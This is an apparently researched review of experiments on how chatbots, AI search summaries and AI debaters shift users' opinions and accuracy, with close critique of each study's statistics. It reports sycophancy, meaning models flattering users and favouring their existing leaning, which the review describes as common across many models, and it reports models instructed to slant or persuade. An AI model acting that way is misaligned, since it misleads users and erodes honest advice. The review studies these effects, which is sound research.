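The experiment gives good evidence that instructing a model to be neutral leads users to different opinions than instructing it to be conservative and, on some topics, than instructing it to be liberal. It can't establish that the neutral model influenced people less than the slanted models. In the budget task, the neutral model also gave advice, and its most common persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, were the same as those of the slanted models.

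### Limits and a similar experiment

Fisher and colleagues list several limits. They studied only American partisans from an online panel that doesn't represent the country, and they measured opinions immediately after chats that averaged just five exchanges. The results also come from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one set of instructions, and that model is now several generations old. The choice of topics also limits the opinion results, since people may be harder to persuade on issues they already care about.

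Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a more familiar issue, US defence spending, in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They collected the data in July and September 2024, before Fisher and colleagues released their paper, so the study was not designed as a replication. The analysis covers 336 people who talked to a chatbot arguing for lower spending, one arguing for higher spending, or a neutral one. Here the neutral chatbot's instructions did ask for "balanced questions and responses" and told it to avoid persuading the user.

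On an eight-point scale, average support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points with the "decrease" chatbot and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the "increase" one. Only the "increase" chatbot's result differed significantly from the neutral one's (p = 0.0087; for the "decrease" chatbot, p = 0.41).

This experiment also lacked a control arm, so it can't show which slanted chatbot had more influence. Users' opinions changed more from before to after with the "decrease" chatbot (−0.44) than with the "increase" chatbot (+0.18), but the "increase" chatbot differed more from the neutral arm (+0.43 against −0.19). Opinions in the neutral arm also dropped, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it might be due to chance.

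Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people hardened their views when a chatbot appealed to values they didn't share, but the evidence is thin. They count 12 of the 35 conservatives who used the "decrease" chatbot as still wanting higher spending. By their own description, however, 8 of those 12 had chosen a lower number for defence and wanted more money for areas such as healthcare or infrastructure.

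## Neutral and slanted answers in AI search

Search engines now answer many queries with text from a language model, in a chat window or a summary above the links. The source documents, the model's instructions or a leading question from the user can slant the answer. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments on whether AI search polarises people.

### Web search and a neutral chatbot

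The first experiment had 115 American participants from Prolific. Each researched one of three questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities) should receive federal funding, or whether to eliminate student loan debt. Participants first rated their attitude on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three queries, wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words, and rated their attitude again.

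Forty people used an ordinary search page, 38 used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three tools drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. For each question, the chatbot's software gave GPT-4 the passages closest in meaning, with instructions to keep a neutral attitude. The chatbot therefore served as the neutral condition, but individual answers could still be unbalanced, because a question about benefits would tend to bring up passages about benefits.

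Sharma and colleagues measured one-sided searching as the share of a person's queries that favoured their own side minus the share that favoured the other side. Someone with three queries for their own side and two for the other would score 20%. Web searchers averaged 1.5%, compared with 15.0% for users of the plain chatbot and 16.2% for users of the version with links. Chatbot users asked about 3.5 questions each, so on average they asked roughly half a question more for their own side than for the other.

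This did not measurably change participants' opinions. In all three arms, average movement towards the participant's own side was between −0.08 and +0.08 points, and the essays were equally one-sided. But participants also read two new articles at the end, one for each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. They agreed more with the article on their own side, by 0.80 points among web searchers and by 1.79 and 1.89 points among the two groups of chatbot users.

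Sharma and colleagues count this gap as polarisation. It is weaker evidence than a change in ratings, because nobody rated the articles before searching, and groups of about 40 people could have differed from the start in ways that the analysis didn't adjust for. The query measure also understates how selective web searchers were, because it ignores which links they opened. They clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed.

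### When the chatbot takes a side

For the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave them a chatbot that either reinforced or opposed their view. The slanted chatbots searched only neutral documents and those supporting the chosen side, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to favor that side. The slant was fairly mild. In pilot tests, a very strong slant made the model promote one side without answering the question, and users lost interest.

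The researchers used the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group, so they did not randomise people between the neutral chatbot and the slanted ones. Differences between the two rounds of recruitment could therefore explain part of the results. The table also includes the web searchers for reference.

| Average result | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Reinforcing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
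|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of own side in queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Opinion change towards own side (points) | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Lead of own side in essay sentences | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Agreement gap between the two articles (points) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

The clearest effect of the reinforcing chatbot was on the questions people asked. Their queries favoured their own side by almost three times as much as with the neutral chatbot, a difference of about one standard deviation. Opinions also moved 0.27 points (0.39 standard deviations) further towards the side people already held than with the neutral chatbot, but this difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Only the differences in queries and in agreement with the articles had p-values below 0.05 in the comparison with the neutral chatbot,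 although Sharma and colleagues report significantly more polarisation on every measure.

The opposing chatbot did little to reduce polarisation. Its users asked about as many one-sided questions as users of the neutral chatbot, and on average their opinions did not move towards the chatbot's side. Their essays did become more balanced (p = 0.05), so they seem to have picked up some of the other side's points without being persuaded by them. Fisher and colleagues' participants often did move towards a chatbot slanted against their own party, perhaps because they were discussing obscure topics, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked for issues on which people already had opinions.

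Participants rated the opposing chatbot as significantly more biased against them than the neutral one, but their ratings of the reinforcing and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). Jakesch and colleagues found a similar pattern with autocomplete. Users who think a search tool is neutral may think so only because it agrees with them.

The average change in the neutral arm was 0.00 points, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Extreme ratings also tend to move back towards the middle when people answer a second time, so without a control arm, a slight hardening of opinion could still produce an average of zero.

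### Even answers to one-sided questions

One of Sharma and colleagues' participants typed, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." A model can answer this accurately, and can answer an opponent's request for the arguments against equally well. Someone checking the model for slant would find that it treats the two requests alike. Yet after three or four such questions, each user has read mostly arguments for the side they already supported.

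Some evidence suggests this happened with the neutral chatbot. Its users spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with their view and 79 seconds reading answers that disagreed, so at least some of its answers must have leaned one way. Users may have read the answers they agreed with more closely, received more of them, or both.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people ask one-sided questions in a chat window because they write in fuller, more opinionated sentences, as they would to another person. But search terms can be one-sided too. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people to write a search term on each of six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided, and their direction was weakly correlated with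 what the person already believed (r between 0.13 and 0.24). The correlation was stronger (0.34) when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had wanted to confirm their belief, so most people who ask leading questions probably don't do so on purpose.

Leung and Urminsky isolated the effect of the question by randomly assigning 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers, from GPT-3.5, explicitly mentioned the other side. The one on the health benefits of caffeine, for example, also listed insomnia and a fast heartbeat as risks. Even so, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates each differed by about half a standard deviation, in the direction of the query. Evidently, adding a caveat at the end of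 a one-sided answer doesn't have the same effect as giving a balanced response.

People in that study did not choose their query, so the result shows what a leading question can do but gives little evidence of how much people's own choice of questions keeps their views from changing. In another of the studies, which tested this more directly, Leung and Urminsky had 751 people search Google about caffeine, half with their own search term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among people given the assigned term. The broader query weakened the link between old and new beliefs (p = 0.029), but most of it remained.

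Developers could make chatbots give broader answers when users ask narrow questions. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 793 people who wrote their own query about how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced viewpoint, with pros and cons and multiple perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words. People who read the balanced answers had a more positive view afterwards of how mental abilities change with age (an average of 3.98, compared with 3.40). Both groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant.

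Leung and Urminsky regard this as a success, because they want search to help people revise their beliefs. The result is less welcome to anyone who hopes that balance reduces influence. If an ordinary answer mostly repeats the user's own assumptions, it may leave their opinion unchanged, while a balanced one may change it. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether this happened.

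Relying on users to correct for the slant in their own questions looks less promising. In a small study of 130 people, those who made a second search held on to their earlier beliefs at least as firmly as those who searched only once. In another study, 431 people searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The two groups' beliefs ended up 1.67 points apart, but only 0.87 points apart when people had first considered how the opposite search might have changed their minds.

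### A one-sided summary of a mixed page

Search engines now place AI summaries on the results page, so many people read one without opening a chat window. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. The page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral.

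The control group saw only these twelve results. The other participants also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, instructed to emphasise only benefits or only harms, had written the summary from the same results, so it added no new information. Participants then rated how good, beneficial and wise the practice was on six-point scales.

Attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group after a summary of benefits, and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the effects Jakesch and colleagues found for slanted autocomplete. The summaries had these effects even though the page also showed eight neutral or opposing results.

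The summary's stance did not affect how much attitudes shifted. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. But Xu and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the two stances directly (p = 0.27 for intentions and 0.10 for policies), so they have not shown that summaries of harms are more persuasive. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top added 0.26 points to its effect on attitudes. The corresponding gain for summaries of benefits was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance.

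The participants could not click on the results and had not chosen the query, so they probably relied on the summary more than people doing their own research would. The control arm shows the effect of a mixed page without AI, but every summary took a side, and no arm tested a balanced summary or a default one like the summaries of historical events that other researchers have studied.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did include neutral content in *From SERPs to Sound*. They had 483 Americans look at a search page with an AI overview and listen to an AI-generated podcast, in either order, on topics such as abortion and whether obesity is a disease. Both favoured one side, the other or neither. Participants rated their attitude from −3 to +3 before, between and after the two.

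Slanted search pages had no clear effect compared with neutral ones. None of the four comparisons was significant, and in three of them opinions moved away from the page's side. The only two significant differences came from podcasts. A supportive podcast heard first moved attitudes 0.64 points further in favour than a neutral one (p = 0.04), and an opposing podcast heard after the search page moved them 0.51 points further against (p = 0.02). With eight comparisons, at least one of these two results could easily be a false positive.

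The apparent conflict with Xu and colleagues' results may be due to where the slant was. Wang and colleagues slanted their pages by reordering the same ten results, five on each side. For the overview, they requested only a short summary of all ten sources. The overviews were therefore probably mixed even on the slanted pages, which may have weakened the effect of the ranking. If so, that is encouraging for balanced summaries, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this and each arm was fairly small.

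### What people learn from searching and chatting

An AI search tool might not change users' average opinion but still teach them less about the debate than a page of links would. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues tested this in *Search or Chat?* (2026). Their 194 participants listed arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or making students wear school uniforms, then researched it and listed arguments again. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, with no assigned stance, and the other used a search engine.

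Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). The two groups also scored almost the same, 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4, on how coherently they explained their opinion and how many perspectives they mentioned. About a third of each group changed their attitude rating. In the chatbot group, 16% strengthened their view, 12% weakened it and 5% switched sides, and the search group's figures were within two percentage points of these.

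The count of new arguments combines both sides, so it shows that people learned about the debate but not whether they learned about both sides equally. A person who found three more reasons for their own view would score the same as one who found three reasons against it. Yu and colleagues planned the study to detect moderate differences, so it could have missed small ones. About two thirds of the participants lived in South Africa, so the results are hard to compare directly with those from American samples.

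Larger trials in the UK tested whether people's beliefs became more accurate. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, 2,858 people judged true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines before and after researching two of these issues, chosen at random, with a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that the two tools were equally effective at strengthening belief in true claims and weakening belief in false ones, across several models and ways of instructing them.

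## Chatbots that give arguments for and against the user's view

Sharma and colleagues tested their neutral and slanted search chatbots on separately recruited groups, but Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested balanced, opposing and reinforcing chatbots in a single experiment. Their balanced chatbot was also more clearly balanced than most of the neutral models described so far, because its instructions required an argument for each side in every reply.

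### One turn with each chatbot

The 83 participants were students aged 21 or over. Each talked to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-3.5. The chatbot first asked whether the student agreed that economic growth helps environmental protection, and why. In the researchers' sample conversation, the user agrees, saying that growth makes people better educated and more aware of the environment. The replies below are illustrative but follow the instructions the researchers gave each chatbot.

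| Chatbot | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Balanced | One argument for your view is that richer countries can pay for environmental education. One against it is that people with higher incomes buy and throw away more. What do you think? |
| Opposing | I understand, but I disagree, because people with higher incomes buy and throw away more. What do you think? |
| Reinforcing | I completely agree, because richer countries can pay for environmental education. What do you think? |

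The balanced and opposing chatbots gave the same number of arguments against the user's view per turn. The balanced chatbot also gave an argument in favour and didn't openly disagree with the user.

The conversation lasted about five minutes, over five to ten rounds. Participants then discussed the same question with someone they believed was another participant. This person was a research assistant, who disagreed with them for about ten minutes using scripted arguments and gradually worked towards a consensus.

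### How many people changed position

Song and colleagues classified each participant's position before and after the chatbot conversation as support for the statement, opposition to it, or no clear stance. Their figures are the rates at which participants changed category, in any direction.

| Chatbot | Changed position | Movement rate | Average words from the chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
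|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 of 29 | 31% | 1,028 | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 16 of 27 | 59% | 605 | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 | 33% | 679 | 5.17 |

Of the 56 people who used the opposing or balanced chatbot, 25 changed position, 16 in the opposing group and 9 in the balanced group. If the choice of chatbot had made no difference, the expected numbers would have been about 12 and 13. A chi-square test found the difference between the groups statistically significant at the 5% level (χ² = 4.51, p = 0.034).

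The same calculation for the opposing and reinforcing chatbots gives about 3.65 (p = 0.056), just short of the cut-off. Nine people changed position in each of the balanced and reinforcing groups, and the two tests fall on different sides of the cut-off only because the balanced group had two more people who didn't change. Song and colleagues correctly report in their results that the opposing and reinforcing groups did not differ significantly, but in their summary table they state that the opposing chatbot produced significantly more change than either of the others.

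The significant difference in movement between the opposing and balanced conditions would not pass the stricter cut-off of 0.0167 that the researchers used when comparing how people talked in the later discussion. They lowered the cut-off there because they were making three comparisons.

Song and colleagues had expected balanced arguments to cause little or no change of opinion. Nearly a third of the balanced group changed position, but the study had no control group to show how many would have done so anyway. That number could be fairly high, since a third of the reinforcing group also changed position, even though they heard almost nothing against their view. That third includes the few who started with no clear stance and then took a side. Some participants may have had a mixed opinion and described it differently the second time. If so, the balanced chatbot may have changed very few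 people's minds.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the balanced chatbot changed fewer people's positions than the reinforcing one, but it does not show that their effects were equal either. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the results are compatible with the share of people who changed position being anywhere from 27 percentage points lower with the balanced chatbot to 22 points higher.

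The three categories also can't show the effect a reinforcing chatbot is most likely to have, which is to strengthen the view a user already holds. Of the 83 participants, 79 took a side at the start, and the only change the researchers could record for them was a move away from it. A supporter of growth who became much more convinced would still have counted as unchanged. The balanced and reinforcing chatbots might therefore have had very different effects on how firmly people held their views, even if the same number of people left their side.

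The rates also don't measure the direction or size of the changes. Someone who went from agreeing to being unsure counts the same as someone who switched sides. The researchers don't report how many people moved towards each answer, so it isn't possible to calculate an overall shift for or against growth. Any such shift would probably have been small, because each chatbot based its arguments on the user's view. The opposing chatbot, for example, argued against growth with users who supported it and in favour of growth with users who were critical of it.

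The most informative comparison is between the balanced and opposing chatbots, which gave users equal numbers of opposing arguments. If those arguments alone changed people's positions, the two groups should have changed position about equally often. The balanced group did so about half as often, even though its chatbot wrote 70% more text. The supporting arguments may have offset the opposing ones, or people may have given way to a chatbot that told them several times in a row that it disagreed. A fourth chatbot that gave only opposing arguments, without claiming to agree with them, would help separate these explanations.

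The topic may have made people unusually easy to persuade. Song and colleagues point out that few participants were likely to see their view of economic growth as part of their identity, and that many may have thought the chatbot knew more than they did.

### Trust, and the conversation afterwards

People trusted the opposing chatbot least, although it changed the most positions. Its average trust rating was significantly lower than the balanced chatbot's (p < 0.001) and the reinforcing chatbot's (p < 0.05). The rating averaged responses to three statements, two of which were that the advice seemed "impartial and independent" and that it seemed objective. A chatbot that gives both sides will naturally score higher on these two than one that always disagrees. The reinforcing chatbot was as one-sided as the opposing one, but its rating was much closer to the balanced chatbot's, which fits the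 earlier evidence that people overlook a slant they agree with.

Two participants also noticed the opposing chatbot changing its position. It had to disagree with whatever they said, so when they adopted its view, it argued for their previous one. Song and colleagues suggest giving each viewpoint its own chatbot, an arrangement similar to the paired AI debaters other researchers have tested.

In the discussion with the confederate, people who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of rounds, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Only the difference between reinforcing and opposing was significant. The test treated each person's roughly six rounds as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. People openly disagreed in only 11% to 14% of rounds across the three groups.

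Song and colleagues write in their discussion section that users of the opposing chatbot were more likely to shift their stance during the later conversation with a person. Their method doesn't support this, because it compares positions before and after the chatbot conversation. The conversation with a person ended only once both people had reached a shared position.

### Thirty decisions with an agreeable chatbot

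In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and included the control arm that Song and colleagues lacked. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30. In some, participants divided money between savings and a stock fund, or between themselves and a stranger. In others, they estimated a tax bill or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation.

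For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The opening message to the chatbot, which participants could edit, stated their leaning. The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief, with nothing about taking a side. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random.

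Two conversations about a group fund show the difference. Participants could put up to $3 into the fund, which would grow by a fifth before being split equally among three people. Both were leaning towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot told one that holding back was tempting but the fund would shrink if everyone thought that way, and that participant contributed $1.61. The other contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot told them to trust their instincts and protect their own interests. These are only examples, and the two might have contributed different amounts anyway.

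Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy in about 10,000 conversations by listing considerations for each side of every decision and having another model, Claude Sonnet 4, identify which ones the chatbot raised. In a sample that research assistants also rated, the model's judgements matched theirs 79% of the time, while the assistants agreed with one another 73% of the time.

To measure polarisation, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had initially leaned towards opposite choices. Without a chatbot, the two groups' averages were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chatbot that pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning would widen this gap.

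| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Considerations opposing it | 38% | 23% |
| Effect on people leaning towards the higher option (SD) | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Effect on people leaning towards the lower option (SD) | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them (SD) | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth, although most of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap, and the difference between the two chatbots was clear (p < 0.001). The baseline chatbot's effects on the two groups nearly cancel out, so an average across all users would have shown almost no influence.

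The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the narrowing was significant in only 10, even by a loose standard (p < 0.10). By a similar standard, the gap widened in one task, in which people stated how much they would pay for coffee.

In three of the tasks, participants chose between two options, so they could only move away from their initial leaning. Song and colleagues' categories have the same problem. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how certain participants were, the overall narrowing in their main comparison fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

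The more sycophantic chatbot affected people's confidence in a way that their choices did not show. After talking to it, people leaning in opposite directions moved 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how confident they were that their own side was right.

### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that a ChatGPT-like chatbot would be sycophantic in this experiment. But 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart, and only 10% predicted that the choices would converge at least as much as they did in the experiment.

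Many of the experts who expected the gap to narrow thought sycophancy would backfire because people would become suspicious of a chatbot that agreed too readily. The results contradict this explanation, because the more sycophantic chatbot did not narrow the gap more than the baseline one. Only 6 of the 249 experts predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would reduce the narrowing.

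### How balanced the baseline was

The baseline chatbot gave default responses, which usually included something on each side. But by Claude's ratings, it also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks, which a balanced response would not do. The 62% to 38% split is closer to even than what Song and colleagues' opposing or reinforcing chatbots were meant to produce, but no arm's chatbot was told to give both sides equal weight.

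The lean in these answers depended on the user, unlike the fixed slants of the partisan chatbots. This pattern also seems typical of current products. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, though about two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot.

The more one-sided chatbot in this experiment had less influence, measured by how far people's choices moved. Leung and Urminsky's comparison of balanced and ordinary search answers had raised this possibility but had no control group to test it. The changes caused by the baseline chatbot also seem to have been partly beneficial, since people's errors on questions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to it.

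### Do opposing considerations cause the moderation?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot moderated choices because it mentioned things people had overlooked. A person leaning one way has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one reason against it may influence them more than several further reasons in favour.

Several findings fit this account. The larger the share of supporting considerations in a task, the less the chatbots narrowed the gap. That share also predicted people's choices better than how much the chatbots agreed with or flattered them. The narrowing was no greater in tasks where people took longer, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it. The researchers also don't think the chatbots just made choices more random, because random choices would not have been more accurate.

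The evidence is still partly correlational, because Conlon and Schwardmann randomised the instructions and not the considerations themselves. The extra sentence changed the chatbot's tone as well as its arguments. Users with doubts may also have steered the chatbot towards more opposing points, then chosen more moderately because of those doubts. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the chatbots' first replies to the standard opening messages, before users could steer them, and the relationship held (p = 0.004). But the tasks that prompted more even replies might also be those where people are easier to persuade.

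The gap was about 0.011 standard deviations wider for each additional percentage point of supporting considerations. If that relationship held down to an even split, a balanced chatbot would narrow the gap by about a third of a standard deviation, more than the baseline chatbot did. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment saw evenly split answers. Song and colleagues' results don't support it, because their evenly split chatbot moved no more people away from their positions than their reinforcing one did, but their groups were too small to rule out such an effect.

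### Political opinions may be different

Most of the 30 tasks were private decisions about money or puzzles with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy might do more harm on questions tied to people's identity. They cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants discussed issues such as gun control with a chatbot given no special instructions, one that validated their beliefs, or one that challenged them.

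According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the same experiments more cautiously, writing that the slanted chatbots sometimes shifted attitudes and the standard ones had no effect. If so, a standard chatbot that moderates people's investment choices may not moderate their views on guns.

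Talking to a model can also widen the spread of opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations about policy with earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discussed the same questions with one another. The standard deviation of people's views rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after they talked to the model, whereas it had fallen after the polls. A wider spread may not mean that people moved further towards their own side, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots generally bring people's views closer together.

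Arguing against one's own view may also change opinions more than it improves feelings toward the other side. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants wrote political arguments with an AI partner, either for or against their own position. The gap between how they felt about supporters of their own party and supporters of the other party shrank more among those who defended their own view (p = 0.008), the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference between the two groups was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

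## Two AI debaters compared with a single adviser

A single chatbot can present both sides of a question, or two models can defend opposite answers while a human judge follows the argument and decides which is right. Researchers first proposed the second format, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend when an opponent could point out its weaknesses.

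Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is correct about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In both formats, the models try to persuade and aren't told to be fair. The difference is that in a debate the judge also hears the case against each answer.

### Judging claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared two AI debaters with a single adviser in a study of 68 people in the United States. They surveyed 650 candidates about COVID-19 and chose 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus ("mainstream" judges) and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Even someone who believes that masks work may not know whether a typical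 claim is true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

Judges first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one in each round. With the single adviser, one copy argued its assigned side for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In both formats, the models could cite source documents. Judges then gave a final answer and a new confidence rating. Each format had 448 sessions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

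The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the session.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges' final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher after a debate than after talking to the single adviser (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

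Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but its advantage over the single adviser was larger for them because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allows for each person judging several claims.

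### Fewer changes of mind, but as many corrections

The percentages in the paper make it possible to work out how many sessions ended with a changed answer.

| Change of answer | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 74 | 79 |
| Right to wrong | 43 | 85 |
| Movement rate | 26% | 37% |

The single adviser corrected as many wrong answers as the debaters did. Debate had the better result because it led only half as many judges to give up a right answer.

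The single adviser often persuaded judges, whether or not it was right. When it correctly disagreed with a judge, the judge switched to its answer in 62 of 83 sessions. When it disagreed and was wrong, the judge still switched in 71 of 140. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but overall judges switched in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser disagreed with them. Mainstream judges abandoned 46 of 76 right answers when the adviser was wrong, which accounts for much of the drop in their accuracy. Sceptical judges abandoned 25 of 64.

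Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after talking to the single adviser. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to the adviser. Mainstream judges who stuck with a wrong answer became 20.0% more confident after hearing the adviser, compared with 9.9% after a debate. People were overconfident in both formats, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

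There was no control arm, so some of the 26% and 37% may have changed their answers anyway. This should affect both formats about equally if the same kinds of people used them, but judges who did any debates averaged 8.8 each, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 did any. Many of the significance tests treat each person's sessions as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

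The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims with AI judges but not with human ones. The final version adds climate claims to the human study and reports that debate's advantage over the single adviser was 4 to 10 percentage points across COVID-19 and climate change. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to 4 for climate change.

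### A test on unfamiliar science

Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full information. Carro and colleagues ran five new experiments with 507 people in total. Each person judged only one debate or consultation, so an earlier session couldn't affect a later one.

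The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers also asked about people's general beliefs, and roughly half of each group started with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research into them, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

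Participants chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence. In the main debate experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words and had to stay consistent with its side's general belief. Without this rule, models trained to be truthful might have moved towards the same position, leaving participants little to decide.

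Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after talking to a single adviser (p = 1.0). These percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would mean 15 more correct answers after a debate and two fewer after talking to a single adviser.

The result supports Rahman and colleagues' finding, but less firmly than the title suggests. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. A significant change in only one group doesn't prove that the formats differ. With those group sizes, the 9-point gap between the final percentages could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). A score of 57.6% correct in a group of 92 is also not clearly better than the 50% that guessing would produce.

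Carro and colleagues also tested whether people applied what they had learned to a related question. After reading about supersonic policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers think this suggests the benefit carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

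More confident people were more often right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of answers from people who rated their confidence at 75 or more. People who started out less confident seemed to improve slightly more, but this difference was not significant.

Some participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Combining people's separate answers by vote worked better. Before the debate, 43.1% of group votes would have been correct, compared with 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). The researchers calculated these votes from individual answers, and the groups never actually voted.

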